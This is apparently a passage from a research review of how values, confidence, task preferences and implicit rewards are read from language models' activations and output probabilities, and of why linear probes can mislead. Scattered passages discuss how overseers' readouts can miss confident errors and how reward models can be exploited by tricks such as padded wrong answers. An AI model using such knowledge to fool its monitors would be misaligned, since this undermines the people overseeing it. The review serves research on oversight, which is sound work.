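On the maths problems, these tests measure confidence, because they compare the axis with Qwen's statements and behaviour, not with whether its answers are right. The programming tests come closer to measuring success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with versions they had damaged in various ways. The axis gave lower scores to programs with bugs, but its scores changed more when they shortened the variable names to single letters. This is a mistake, because shorter names make a program harder to read but don't stop it working.

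### How training changes the value axis

Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Afterwards, the copies chose their word 88% of the time. That word scored highest on the value axis in 36.2% of cases, up from 21%, roughly the rate expected by chance. When told to use the preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote programs with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident. Other words had no such effect.

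Training had linked a word to reward, and using that word as a variable name changed how the model behaved on an unrelated task, even though a variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works. An overseer could easily misread this change in behavior.

Two other cases show how much the value read from a model depends on its training. On about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage, scored highest. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The pretrained version of Qwen did not show this pattern. In the second case, training on the questions and answers of one benchmark raised the scores of correct answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not to questions from another. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as growing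 confidence, but the training also made answers in that style more familiar, which could have raised their scores too.

The paper acknowledges that most of its analysis covers one fairly small model, and that the researchers mainly tested situations where they had strong expectations about the result. It also warns that a direction built from one artificial game may contain peculiarities of that game. The interpretation of the axis is loose. Among the 30 tokens the axis promotes most, the paper highlights encouraging ones, such as the Chinese for "bonus points", but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission".

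### Task preferences

A model can also favour some tasks over others, whatever its chances of doing them well. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) measured this in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The experimenters showed it two tasks at a time, let it choose which to do, and gave each of 10,000 tasks a score μ such that

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

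They then fitted a linear readout that predicts a task's score from the activations produced when the prompt contains only that task, not a choice between tasks. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.86. It correctly predicted which of two tasks Gemma would choose 77% of the time. The fitted scores themselves predict only about 87% of choices correctly.

To check that the readout wasn't just detecting maths problems, the experimenters fitted it on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation was still 0.82. Another test changed Gemma's preferences with instructions such as "You hate cheese". Gemma then chose tasks about cheese less often, and the readout's scores for those tasks fell too. Across many such instructions, changes in the readout correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose the tasks concerned. A readout that only detected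 topics would not have changed in this way.

At first, steering changed Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on tasks where it was undecided. The full paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), reports a far larger effect. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. Gilg and colleagues steered at layer 23, although preferences were most readable at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a quantity is not always the best one for changing it. Steering did not work on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, although the readout there was even more accurate.

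### Learned feedback

Developers often train models on ratings of their outputs, and it may be possible to read from a model's activations which outputs the ratings rewarded. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tested this on small models in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. In one experiment, they trained models to be helpful and harmless, and a readout of the activations separated good texts from bad ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. In another, they rewarded toxic text, swapped the good and bad labels to match, and got nearly the same accuracy.

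A readout that detects toxicity would score equally well in both experiments, because the researchers supplied the sign. The high scores therefore don't show that the models had learned the feedback.

A third experiment used a finer measure and got much worse results. The reward depended on a dictionary that rates how positive each word is, and the readouts had to recover the ratings. Their labels were based on how far a word's activations lay from those of a neutral word. The rank correlation between the readouts' estimates and the true ratings was between 0.02 and 0.09 in three models, and only the highest was statistically significant. The readouts usually got the sign right, although one gave "precious" a negative score when the dictionary rates it as strongly positive. Separating good from bad is evidently much easier than recovering the size of a reward. The readouts were also less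 accurate for words that the models rarely used, possibly because the models had not learned those ratings.

### What pretraining contributes

The task-preference study also fitted a readout to the pretrained version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, using the instruction-trained version's choices as labels. On held-out topics the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the instruction-trained model and 0.35 for a small text encoder, a network that summarises what a text is about. This seems to suggest that training only on text prediction gives a model much of what it needs to represent preferences.

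A reader objected that the 22-million-parameter encoder was far too small for a fair comparison. The experimenters repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter encoder, which did almost as well as pretrained Gemma. So the pretrained result may only show that a detailed description of a task helps to predict whether an assistant will choose it. The instruction-trained model still did better than the large encoder, but possibly just because later training teaches a model to gather information about a task at the token the readout uses.

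The strongest evidence that models represent value before reinforcement learning comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained models in a maze with no emotional content and extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another, nearly opposite, for punished ones. Steering along the punishment direction made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and refuse requests, even on unrelated tasks. It had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing representation of how well things are going for the model, relative to its goals.

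This is consistent with pretraining producing a general representation of things going well or badly, and later training determining which situations count as good or bad. The Chatbot Arena results are also consistent with this, since the pattern there appeared only after later training. A direct test for value in the narrower sense would have a pretrained model finish many partial answers, count how often it succeeds, and fit a readout to those counts. The test would need a text encoder of similar size as a baseline.

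### Success, confidence and liking

These studies measure three different quantities, and researchers have used words like "value" and "reward" for all of them.

| Quantity | How to measure it directly | Readouts closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Finish the answer many times and count how often it is right | Correctness readouts, value neurons |
| Confidence | Ask whether the answer is right, or watch for backtracking | Value axis |
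| Liking | Offer pairs of tasks and record the choices | Task-preference readouts |

A model's chance of answering correctly is a value in the sense of reinforcement learning, with a correct answer as the reward, but its confidence and its liking for a task are not. Confidence is at best the model's estimate of that chance, and the estimate can be wrong. Liking may have little to do with either. Gemma's preference for maths doesn't mean it will solve the problem it picks, and a model that avoids a harmful request might be able to carry it out.

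Jiang and colleagues separated confidence from liking in the models they had trained to prefer a word. The value axis responded to the preferred word in the model's own answer but not in the user's list of options, and steering the word's activations in that list along the axis didn't make the model choose it more often. They built a second direction by comparing the paragraph in which the player first satisfies the criterion with the next paragraph, after the user has approved. This direction responded to the preferred word in both places, and steering along it raised the chance of choosing a word from 37.7% to 44.1%. They conclude that the second direction represents how good something is in general, while the value axis represents confidence in the model's current course.

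The expected reward rises between those two paragraphs because the player's guess has been confirmed. The second direction therefore fits the textbook definition of value at least as well as the named direction does.

In other experiments the quantities overlap. The readout that Gilg and colleagues fitted to task choices also separates true statements from false ones, with average scores almost two standard deviations apart in Gemma. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found that many kinds of evaluative judgment share one dominant dimension. This seems to conflict with the finding that different kinds of correctness have nearly independent directions, but both could be true if models have a strong shared signal and weaker task-specific ones.

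The three quantities should also overlap somewhat in ordinary data. A well-trained assistant is usually more confident when it is right, and its training rewarded true statements. A readout of any one quantity will therefore predict the others fairly well on a typical test set, and a high AUC won't show which one it measures. To find out, a researcher needs cases where the quantities differ, such as problems that the model confidently gets wrong and easy tasks that it avoids. The confident errors matter most to an overseer who wants warning of mistakes, because a readout of confidence would give no warning of them.

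## Rewards computed from a model's output probabilities

Fitting a readout requires access to a model's activations and usually labels as well. A researcher can avoid needing either by treating a language model as a soft-optimal agent and working out which reward would make it write the way it does. This implicit reward is computed entirely from the model's output probabilities.

### From scores to rewards

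A language model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If f(s,a) is the score of token a after the text s, the probability of a is

π(a|s) = exp(f(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(f(s,b)/λ)

where λ is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the text is. A soft-optimal agent chooses its actions by the same formula, with action values in place of scores. One can therefore take the scores to be action values, and the state value is then V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(f(s,b)/λ).

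Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that, under mild assumptions, each set of action values in text generation corresponds to exactly one reward. They warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

To find the reward, one runs the Bellman equation backwards. Adding a token to the text leads to exactly one new state s′, so without discounting the action value is the token's reward plus V(s′). This gives

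r(s,a) = f(s,a) − V(s′)

with V set to 0 once the answer is finished. Since f(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s), this is the reward formula from Cao and colleagues' theorem, without discounting:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Now add up the rewards over a whole answer. The value subtracted at each token cancels with the value added at the next one, and only the first value remains:

total reward = λ log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt)

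All answers to a prompt share the last term, so ranking them by total reward is the same as ranking them by probability.

### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?", an answer consists of one word and one punctuation mark, and λ is 1. The scores in the table are invented.

| Text so far | Scores for the next token | V |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | "Yes" 2, "No" 1 | 2.31 |
| The prompt and "Yes" | Full stop 3, exclamation mark 0 | 3.05 |
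| The prompt and "No" | Full stop 1, exclamation mark 1 | 1.69 |

In the answer "Yes.", the word has a reward of 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 and the full stop has a reward of 3 − 0 = 3, for a total of 1.95. In "No.", the word has a reward of 1 − 1.69 = −0.69 and the full stop has a reward of 1, for a total of 0.31. The totals differ by 1.64, which is the log of the ratio of the probability of "Yes." (0.70) to that of "No." (0.13).

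Adding 5 to both scores in the second row leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the reward for "Yes" falls to −6.05 and the reward for the full stop rises to 8. The total is still 1.95. Training on next-token prediction depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent such shifts. This free parameter in the scores, which Rafailov and colleagues point out, is a form of the usual ambiguity about rewards. An overseer who tracked V would see it jump by 5 after "Yes", although the model's behaviour was the same.

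A second problem with the example is that the wrong answer gets the higher reward. The number 91 is 7 × 13, but this imaginary model learned from people who mostly think it is prime.

### The assumption about the writers

Developers usually train a separate reward model on human preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward derived above, which they call the endogenous reward, could replace this separate model. Because of the ambiguity, their first theorem covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They use the logistic function to convert the difference between the two answers' total rewards into a probability of preferring one over the other.

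The theorem assumes that the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for the true reward. Under that assumption, the preference probabilities from the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most λHε/2, where H is the number of tokens in an answer and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With 500 tokens, λ = 1 and an ε of only 0.01, the bound is 2.5, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

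The assumption about the writers is a bigger problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes it as the assumption that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. But people write to sell things, to amuse their friends and to win arguments, and they are often wrong. If we treat them all as one soft-optimal agent, whatever they write most often counts as what they value most. Li and colleagues themselves explain that an answer gets a higher reward if it is frequent in the training data. They also warn that a model trained on this reward could amplify its own biases and reward itself for false statements that fit the patterns it has learned.

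*LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove the ambiguity by choosing the smallest reward that fits the data. This makes the reward unique, but the choice is a convention, and the writers' actual reward may not be the smallest one.

A second theorem by Li and colleagues bounds how far a model falls short of the writers before and after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Under the same assumption, the base model's shortfall is at most proportional to H²ε, because one odd token can lead it into unfamiliar text where it makes more errors. After training, the bound is proportional to Hε. This is a better guarantee, but it doesn't prove that training reduces the actual shortfall. Total reward is log-probability plus a constant, so the policy with the highest reward always gives the base model's most probable answer, which in the example is that 91 is prime.

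### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a scorer has to pick the better of two answers. Their reward was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best of three other methods that need no training. Its accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but not far above guessing on maths (56.7%) and code (53.2%).

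These numbers are impressive for a method with no training of its own, but they are weak evidence for the theory. First, the scorer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone produces a good reward. Second, Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight in the experiments, so the score was not the total reward from the theorem. The settings differed between benchmarks. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 3% after about 48 tokens. With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary shifts in the model's scores can affect which answer wins.

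The reward also depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues told the model to judge as an academic would, it chose the preferred answer in 76.9% of academic cases, compared with 30.4% of the same cases when they gave it instructions for entertainment. This flexibility is convenient, but it means the overseer's instructions partly determine which answers count as good.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a frozen copy of itself as the source of reward. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1% to 22.8%). In their printed example, the original model's answer degenerates into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Part of the gain may therefore come from less rambling output, as one would expect from training a model towards its most probable answers. They did not compare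 the result with training on a meaningless reward, which would have helped to show how much the endogenous reward contributed.

### Comparing two models

The probability of an answer depends on how common its words are as well as on how good it is. One can correct for this by comparing the model with a reference model, usually the same network before preference training. The reward for a token is then

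r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − λ log π_ref(a|s)

A token gets a positive reward if preference training made it more likely. Rafailov and colleagues study this reward in models trained by direct preference optimisation and prove that it can represent any reward over tokens, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. The preference labels supply information that ordinary text lacks, so using this reward doesn't require assuming that the text's writers were near-optimal.

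In their theory, each token's reward is its advantage, which is what an overseer would need to locate a mistake. They illustrate this with summaries of a Reddit post about a job offer. In one summary, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The trained model gave low rewards to the wrong words and about the same rewards as before to the rest, even though its training labels only compared whole summaries. They call this evidence qualitative, since it consists of a few examples.

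The absolute level of the reward is less useful, and an overseer shouldn't read a negative score as a warning. Before preference training, the two models are identical, so every answer scores 0. Once they differ, the average score of the reference model's own answers must be negative. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first. When they do, the preferred answers' scores tend to fall below zero too, even while their lead over the rejected ones grows.

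Searching for high-scoring answers also has limits. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step to extend. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries with ones that people had preferred. Keeping five partial answers raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

### Why wording matters so much

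An explicit reward model instead computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the answer. Even when explicit and implicit reward models start from the same network and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss, the implicit ones often do worse on new answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace this to the implicit models' dependence on the exact tokens in an answer in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

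Consider one training step on a pair of answers, with the network's activations held fixed so that only the output weights change. Let h be the activations at the end of a new answer, and let h⁺ and h⁻ be those at the end of the preferred and rejected answers. In an explicit model, the new answer's reward changes in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where the dot means multiplying matching activations and adding up the results. The words in the answers matter only through the activations. If "Sure, I agree" produces activations similar to those of "Yes, absolutely", then rewarding one also rewards the other.

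The corresponding formula for an implicit model compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Each comparison has a coefficient that is positive when the two tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, because probabilities have to add up to 1. For example, making "Yes" more likely after a question takes probability away from "Sure", which means the same thing. Training can therefore lower the reward of a good answer because it resembles the preferred one in meaning but not in wording.

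Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers. If neither of two tokens appeared as an answer in training, an implicit model ranks them with an accuracy of exactly 0.5, however long it trains. Training on a preference pair changes only the output weights of the two tokens in it, so it doesn't affect how the model ranks two unseen tokens. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the activations separate good answers from bad ones.

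In a first experiment, they trained small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had shifted the implicit models toward the paraphrases that disagreed.

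They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy at picking the better of two answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
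| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results fit the theory when only the wording changes. But implicit models did ten points better than explicit ones when both moved from chat to maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why.

A rival explanation is that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never produced a correct route itself. This is possible because the reward measures a change in probability. A correct answer that becomes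 20 times more likely gets a high reward even if its probability only rises from one in a billion to one in 50 million.

### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Explicit reward models also start out as language models, and they keep some of what they learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied "values" in the everyday sense of what people care about. They gave ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then recorded how highly each model ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals (success, ability), and the other covers communion, meaning relationships (love, friendship).

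Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, so the models were not simply favouring familiar words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the output probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been through pretraining. They also used an implicit reward to compare the two families directly. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, then log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that this gives huge scores to junk. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100 million scores 9.2, while a word that goes from 0.1% to 10% scores only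 4.6. They therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost zero and the real word scores 0.23. When Christian and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model in this way, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens in the models' shared vocabulary. "Love" scored second lowest, above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

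Preference training reduces the gap, but it takes a lot of data. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that did not close the gap between models built on Llama and those built on Qwen, because the Qwen models favour communion even more strongly than the Gemma models do. Some publicly available reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

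These tests show that two overseers could use the same preference data and still end up with rewards that favour different things. The tests cover one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, so they don't show how much the bias would matter when a reward model scores a long answer.

### Steering a model and asking for a "Yes"

One can also show a language model an answer, ask whether it is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of their endogenous reward in which the scored output is the single token "Yes". But Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind generalise like explicit ones. This is probably because the score always comes from the same token, so the wording of the answer affects the score only through the activations.

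*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) combines this question with steering. The experimenters run the model on up to 130 labelled examples of good and bad answers and average the outputs of its attention heads at the last token of the input. They then search by trial and error for the heads that matter most for judging correctly. When the model judges a new answer, they replace the outputs of those heads with the saved averages and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

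RewardBench also tests whether a model can pick the better answer. Using the probability of "Yes" without steering, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Steering raised its accuracy to 77.2%, and 12 examples were enough to reach 76.1%. Asking the model directly which answer was better gave 72.0%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the labelled examples and the activations. A method that uses the examples to classify answers from attention-head outputs, without asking for a "Yes", reached 74.5%.

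The experimenters also built a benchmark of wrong answers that exploit known weaknesses of reward models. When they made the wrong answers longer, the Qwen model chose the correct answer 1.4% of the time when asked directly, and 78.4% of the time after steering with 80 examples of the same trick. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, reached 49.2% after the same steering. The overseer knew about the trick and had labelled examples of it, so these results don't measure how well steering would protect against a trick nobody had noticed. The method also helps less on broad subjects like maths, where a few dozen examples can't cover everything that makes an answer good.

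## Why linear readouts can mislead

A network may have a value estimate that a linear readout fails to find, and a readout that scores well may still be useless for choosing actions. Researchers have seen both problems in games, where they can check the readout against the right answer.

### Wrong coordinates

The best-known case of a linear readout missing information comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. Linear readouts of the network correctly identified squares as black, white or empty about three quarters of the time. Readouts with an extra non-linear layer were right 98% of the time, so the network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

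The labels were the problem, because the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that linear readouts using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers.

The original score of about 75% is roughly what a readout would get by detecting only which squares are empty. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, and an empty square has the same label in both schemes. A readout that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score 50% + 25% = 75%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which repeated the test, also attributes the linear black-and-white score to the placement of discs alone.

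The network also uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. When the experimenters changed a disc's owner by adding one of these directions to the activations at every layer, the network mostly predicted the moves legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong moves from 2.72 to 0.10.

The same mistake could lead a researcher to miss a chess network's value estimate. Suppose one activation, h, is +1 when the player to move is winning and −1 when that player is losing. The researcher fits a readout to the label "White won", using equal numbers of the four cases in the table.

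| To move | Winning | h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | +1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 0 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
| Black | Black | +1 | 0 |

The average label is 0.5 whether h is +1 or −1, so the best weight for h is zero. A second activation, t, might be +1 on White's turns and −1 on Black's. The average label is also 0.5 for both values of t, so t gets no weight either. The readout therefore outputs 0.5 for every position, even though h and t together determine who is winning. The correct formula is 0.5 + 0.5 × h × t, which a linear readout can't compute because a weighted sum can't multiply two activations.

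If the researcher used only positions with White to move, the same readout would be perfect on the test set and exactly wrong whenever Black is to move.

Using a separate readout for each side's turns, as Karvonen does, avoids the problem. A board game also has only a few plausible labelling schemes to try. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the broader lesson that a model's variables may not be the ones researchers expect.

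### Non-linear readouts

A non-linear readout, such as a small neural network, can learn to multiply h by t, so it would have found the value without anyone guessing the right labels. Comparing non-linear readouts with linear ones may show how a network stores information, but only if the comparison is fair.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B guide an agent through mazes written as text. A readout received the model's activations and one cell's x and y coordinates, and classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding around a smaller maze. With a small neural network as the readout, about 70% of the classifications were correct, compared with 39.1% for a linear readout. The experimenters took this as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

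But the linear readout could not have worked, however the model stored the maze. Its score for "this cell is the goal" has the form

w·h + ux + vy + b

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. The activations are the same for every cell in a maze, so subtracting the scores of two cells leaves only u(x₁ − x₂) + v(y₁ − y₂). The readout therefore ranks the cells in the same order in every maze. To find the goal, it would have to use the coordinates to look up the right part of the activations, which a weighted sum can't do. A fairer test would fit a separate linear readout for each cell, as Karvonen did for the squares of a chessboard.

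The experimenters also fitted readouts for the number of steps to the goal, which can't be looked up in any one cell of the maze. Of the quantities in the study, this is the closest to value, because the optimal value of a state depends only on its distance to the goal. Before the model had reasoned about the maze, the linear readout was off by 3.40 steps on average (r² = 0.42) and the small network by 3.16 (r² = 0.40). After reasoning, the small network again had the lower average error but also the lower r². The evidence for non-linear encoding is therefore much weaker for distance to the goal than for the map.

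Non-linear readouts also have a drawback. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the non-linear readout in the first Othello study might itself have computed the board state. Similarly, a large enough readout could learn to evaluate chess positions from the locations of the pieces. An overseer could still use such a readout, but it would be a new chess engine trained on the researcher's labels, and it would not use anything the original network had learned about who is winning.

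### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) offers a way to measure how much a readout can learn by itself. For a readout that identifies parts of speech, the researcher gives every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trains the same kind of readout on these labels. That readout can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the readout's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On parts of speech, linear readouts were more selective than small networks with similar accuracy.

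One could test a value readout by assigning a random result to each chess opening and checking whether the readout learns these results. If it does, it can recognise openings, so some of its score on real results may come from memorising which openings tend to win.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to readouts that predict whether activations copied from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a readout could do well just by detecting position in the text. The paper uses two controls:

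- All activations from the same position get the same random label. A readout can learn these labels only by working out the position.
- The real labels are shuffled among activations from the same position. The success rate at each position stays the same, but the labels no longer show which activations succeeded.

All 50 readouts in the main analysis had a higher AUC than the shuffled control, so they must detect something besides position. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

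When a readout predicts a number, such as an expected game result, one can compare errors instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) divides the readout's error by its error on shuffled labels and subtracts the result from 1. A value readout with an average error of 0.30, and 0.40 on shuffled labels, would score 0.25.

Some researchers criticise control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a readout method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A model's activations usually identify the current word, so a capable readout can learn a random label for each word. High accuracy on a control task therefore shows that the readout could memorise labels, but not that it did so on the real task.

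### Correlates of value

A readout can pass every control task and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a readout meant to recover a chess network's predicted value might detect material instead. Control tasks test whether a readout is memorising, and this one isn't, because material is present in the network's activations and predicts who wins.

Suppose one side has more material in 70% of chess positions, and that side wins 85% of those games, ignoring draws. A readout that only counts material would pick the winner in 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5% of all positions. But it would do no better than chance when material is equal, and would usually be wrong after a sound sacrifice.

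To check whether a readout relies on a correlate, one can test it where the correlate can't help. In chess, this means using only positions with equal material, or positions where the side with less material won. For language models, one can fit the readout on some topics and test it on another, as in the study of Gemma's task preferences. If longer answers are more often wrong, one can compare right and wrong answers of the same length. The Pong readout that tracked the ball would have failed a similar test limited to moments when the ball was on one side.

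These tests detect only the correlates that someone has thought of, and some are easy to miss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct chess positions from an early layer of a network, where linear readouts find little information about the board. The reconstruction still scored 0.52 out of 1 when the score counted pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces haven't moved in a typical position, so one can guess where they are without any representation of the current board.

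A held-out topic can also share a correlate with the topics used for fitting. For example, a readout that detects a confident tone might work on maths, history and cooking, but fail when a confident writer is wrong.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Even if a readout measures the right quantity, the network may not act on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions a language model had answered wrongly, a linear readout of its final layer identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

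*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* tested whether changing a decoded belief would change an agent's behavior. Two reinforcement-learning agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither knew the other's goal. By the fifth step, a linear readout of one agent's activations could identify its partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.903 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The experimenter then added the readout's direction for a particular corridor to the activations. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action but didn't change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction (1.35 times as large).

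The experimenter suggests that the policy depends on a different direction from the one that best predicts the partner's corridor. Alternatively, the readout may have picked up something simpler than a belief. The agent could see its partner moving, and by the fifth step the partner's position may have revealed its corridor. A readout fitted to the positions alone would have helped to settle this.

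*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured how much language models lose by not using information in their activations. In one game, a model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions, and the opponent picks each action with a fixed probability that the model isn't told. A linear readout estimated this probability from the model's activations. In about 95% of games, the best action against that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. Adding the readout's direction to the activations moved the model's choices the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, one model's choices moved the expected way only about half of the time.

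This is good evidence that the models play badly given the information in their prompts, but weaker evidence that they have formed an accurate belief and ignored it. The probability that the opponent chooses each action is close to the fraction of past rounds in which it chose that action, and a linear readout given just the game history estimated this probability nearly as well as a readout of the models' activations. On harder questions, such as the game's equilibrium strategies, the readout of the history stayed near chance while the readout of the activations did better, so the models had evidently computed something relevant to those questions.

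Evidence from chess conflicts on whether networks use the boards that linear readouts recover. When Karvonen deleted a piece from a network's internal representation of the board, the network mostly played as though the piece were gone. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained 24 chess networks and found that the recovered boards had no causal role in most of them.

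The main test used adversaries that play legal moves and try to provoke an illegal reply. One adversary looks for the move that makes an illegal reply most likely, and another looks for the move after which the board readout is least accurate. If the network relied on the board that the readout recovers, moves that make the readout less accurate should also make illegal replies more common.

In a network trained on 16 million human games, the first adversary provoked an illegal move in about 39% of games, the second in about 6%, and random moves in 10.7%. Only 19% of the illegal moves that the second adversary provoked would have been legal on the board that the readout recovered. In most cases, then, the readout had enough of the position right to rule out the move that the network played.

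The two results may be compatible. The adversary study took its readouts from the last layer, while Karvonen found the board easiest to read at layer 12 of 16. A network could use its internal board to choose a move in the middle layers and still carry an unused copy of it in the last layer. The adversary study also found that changing the last layer's activations to improve the board readout has almost no effect on the move prediction. But two directions in a space of 768 activations are usually nearly perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

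A network can also use its internal representation of the board for only part of its work. In the second half of Othello games, the Othello network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Editing the board representation still changes the network's moves, so it probably combines that representation with some simpler method.

### Parts of a readout that don't matter

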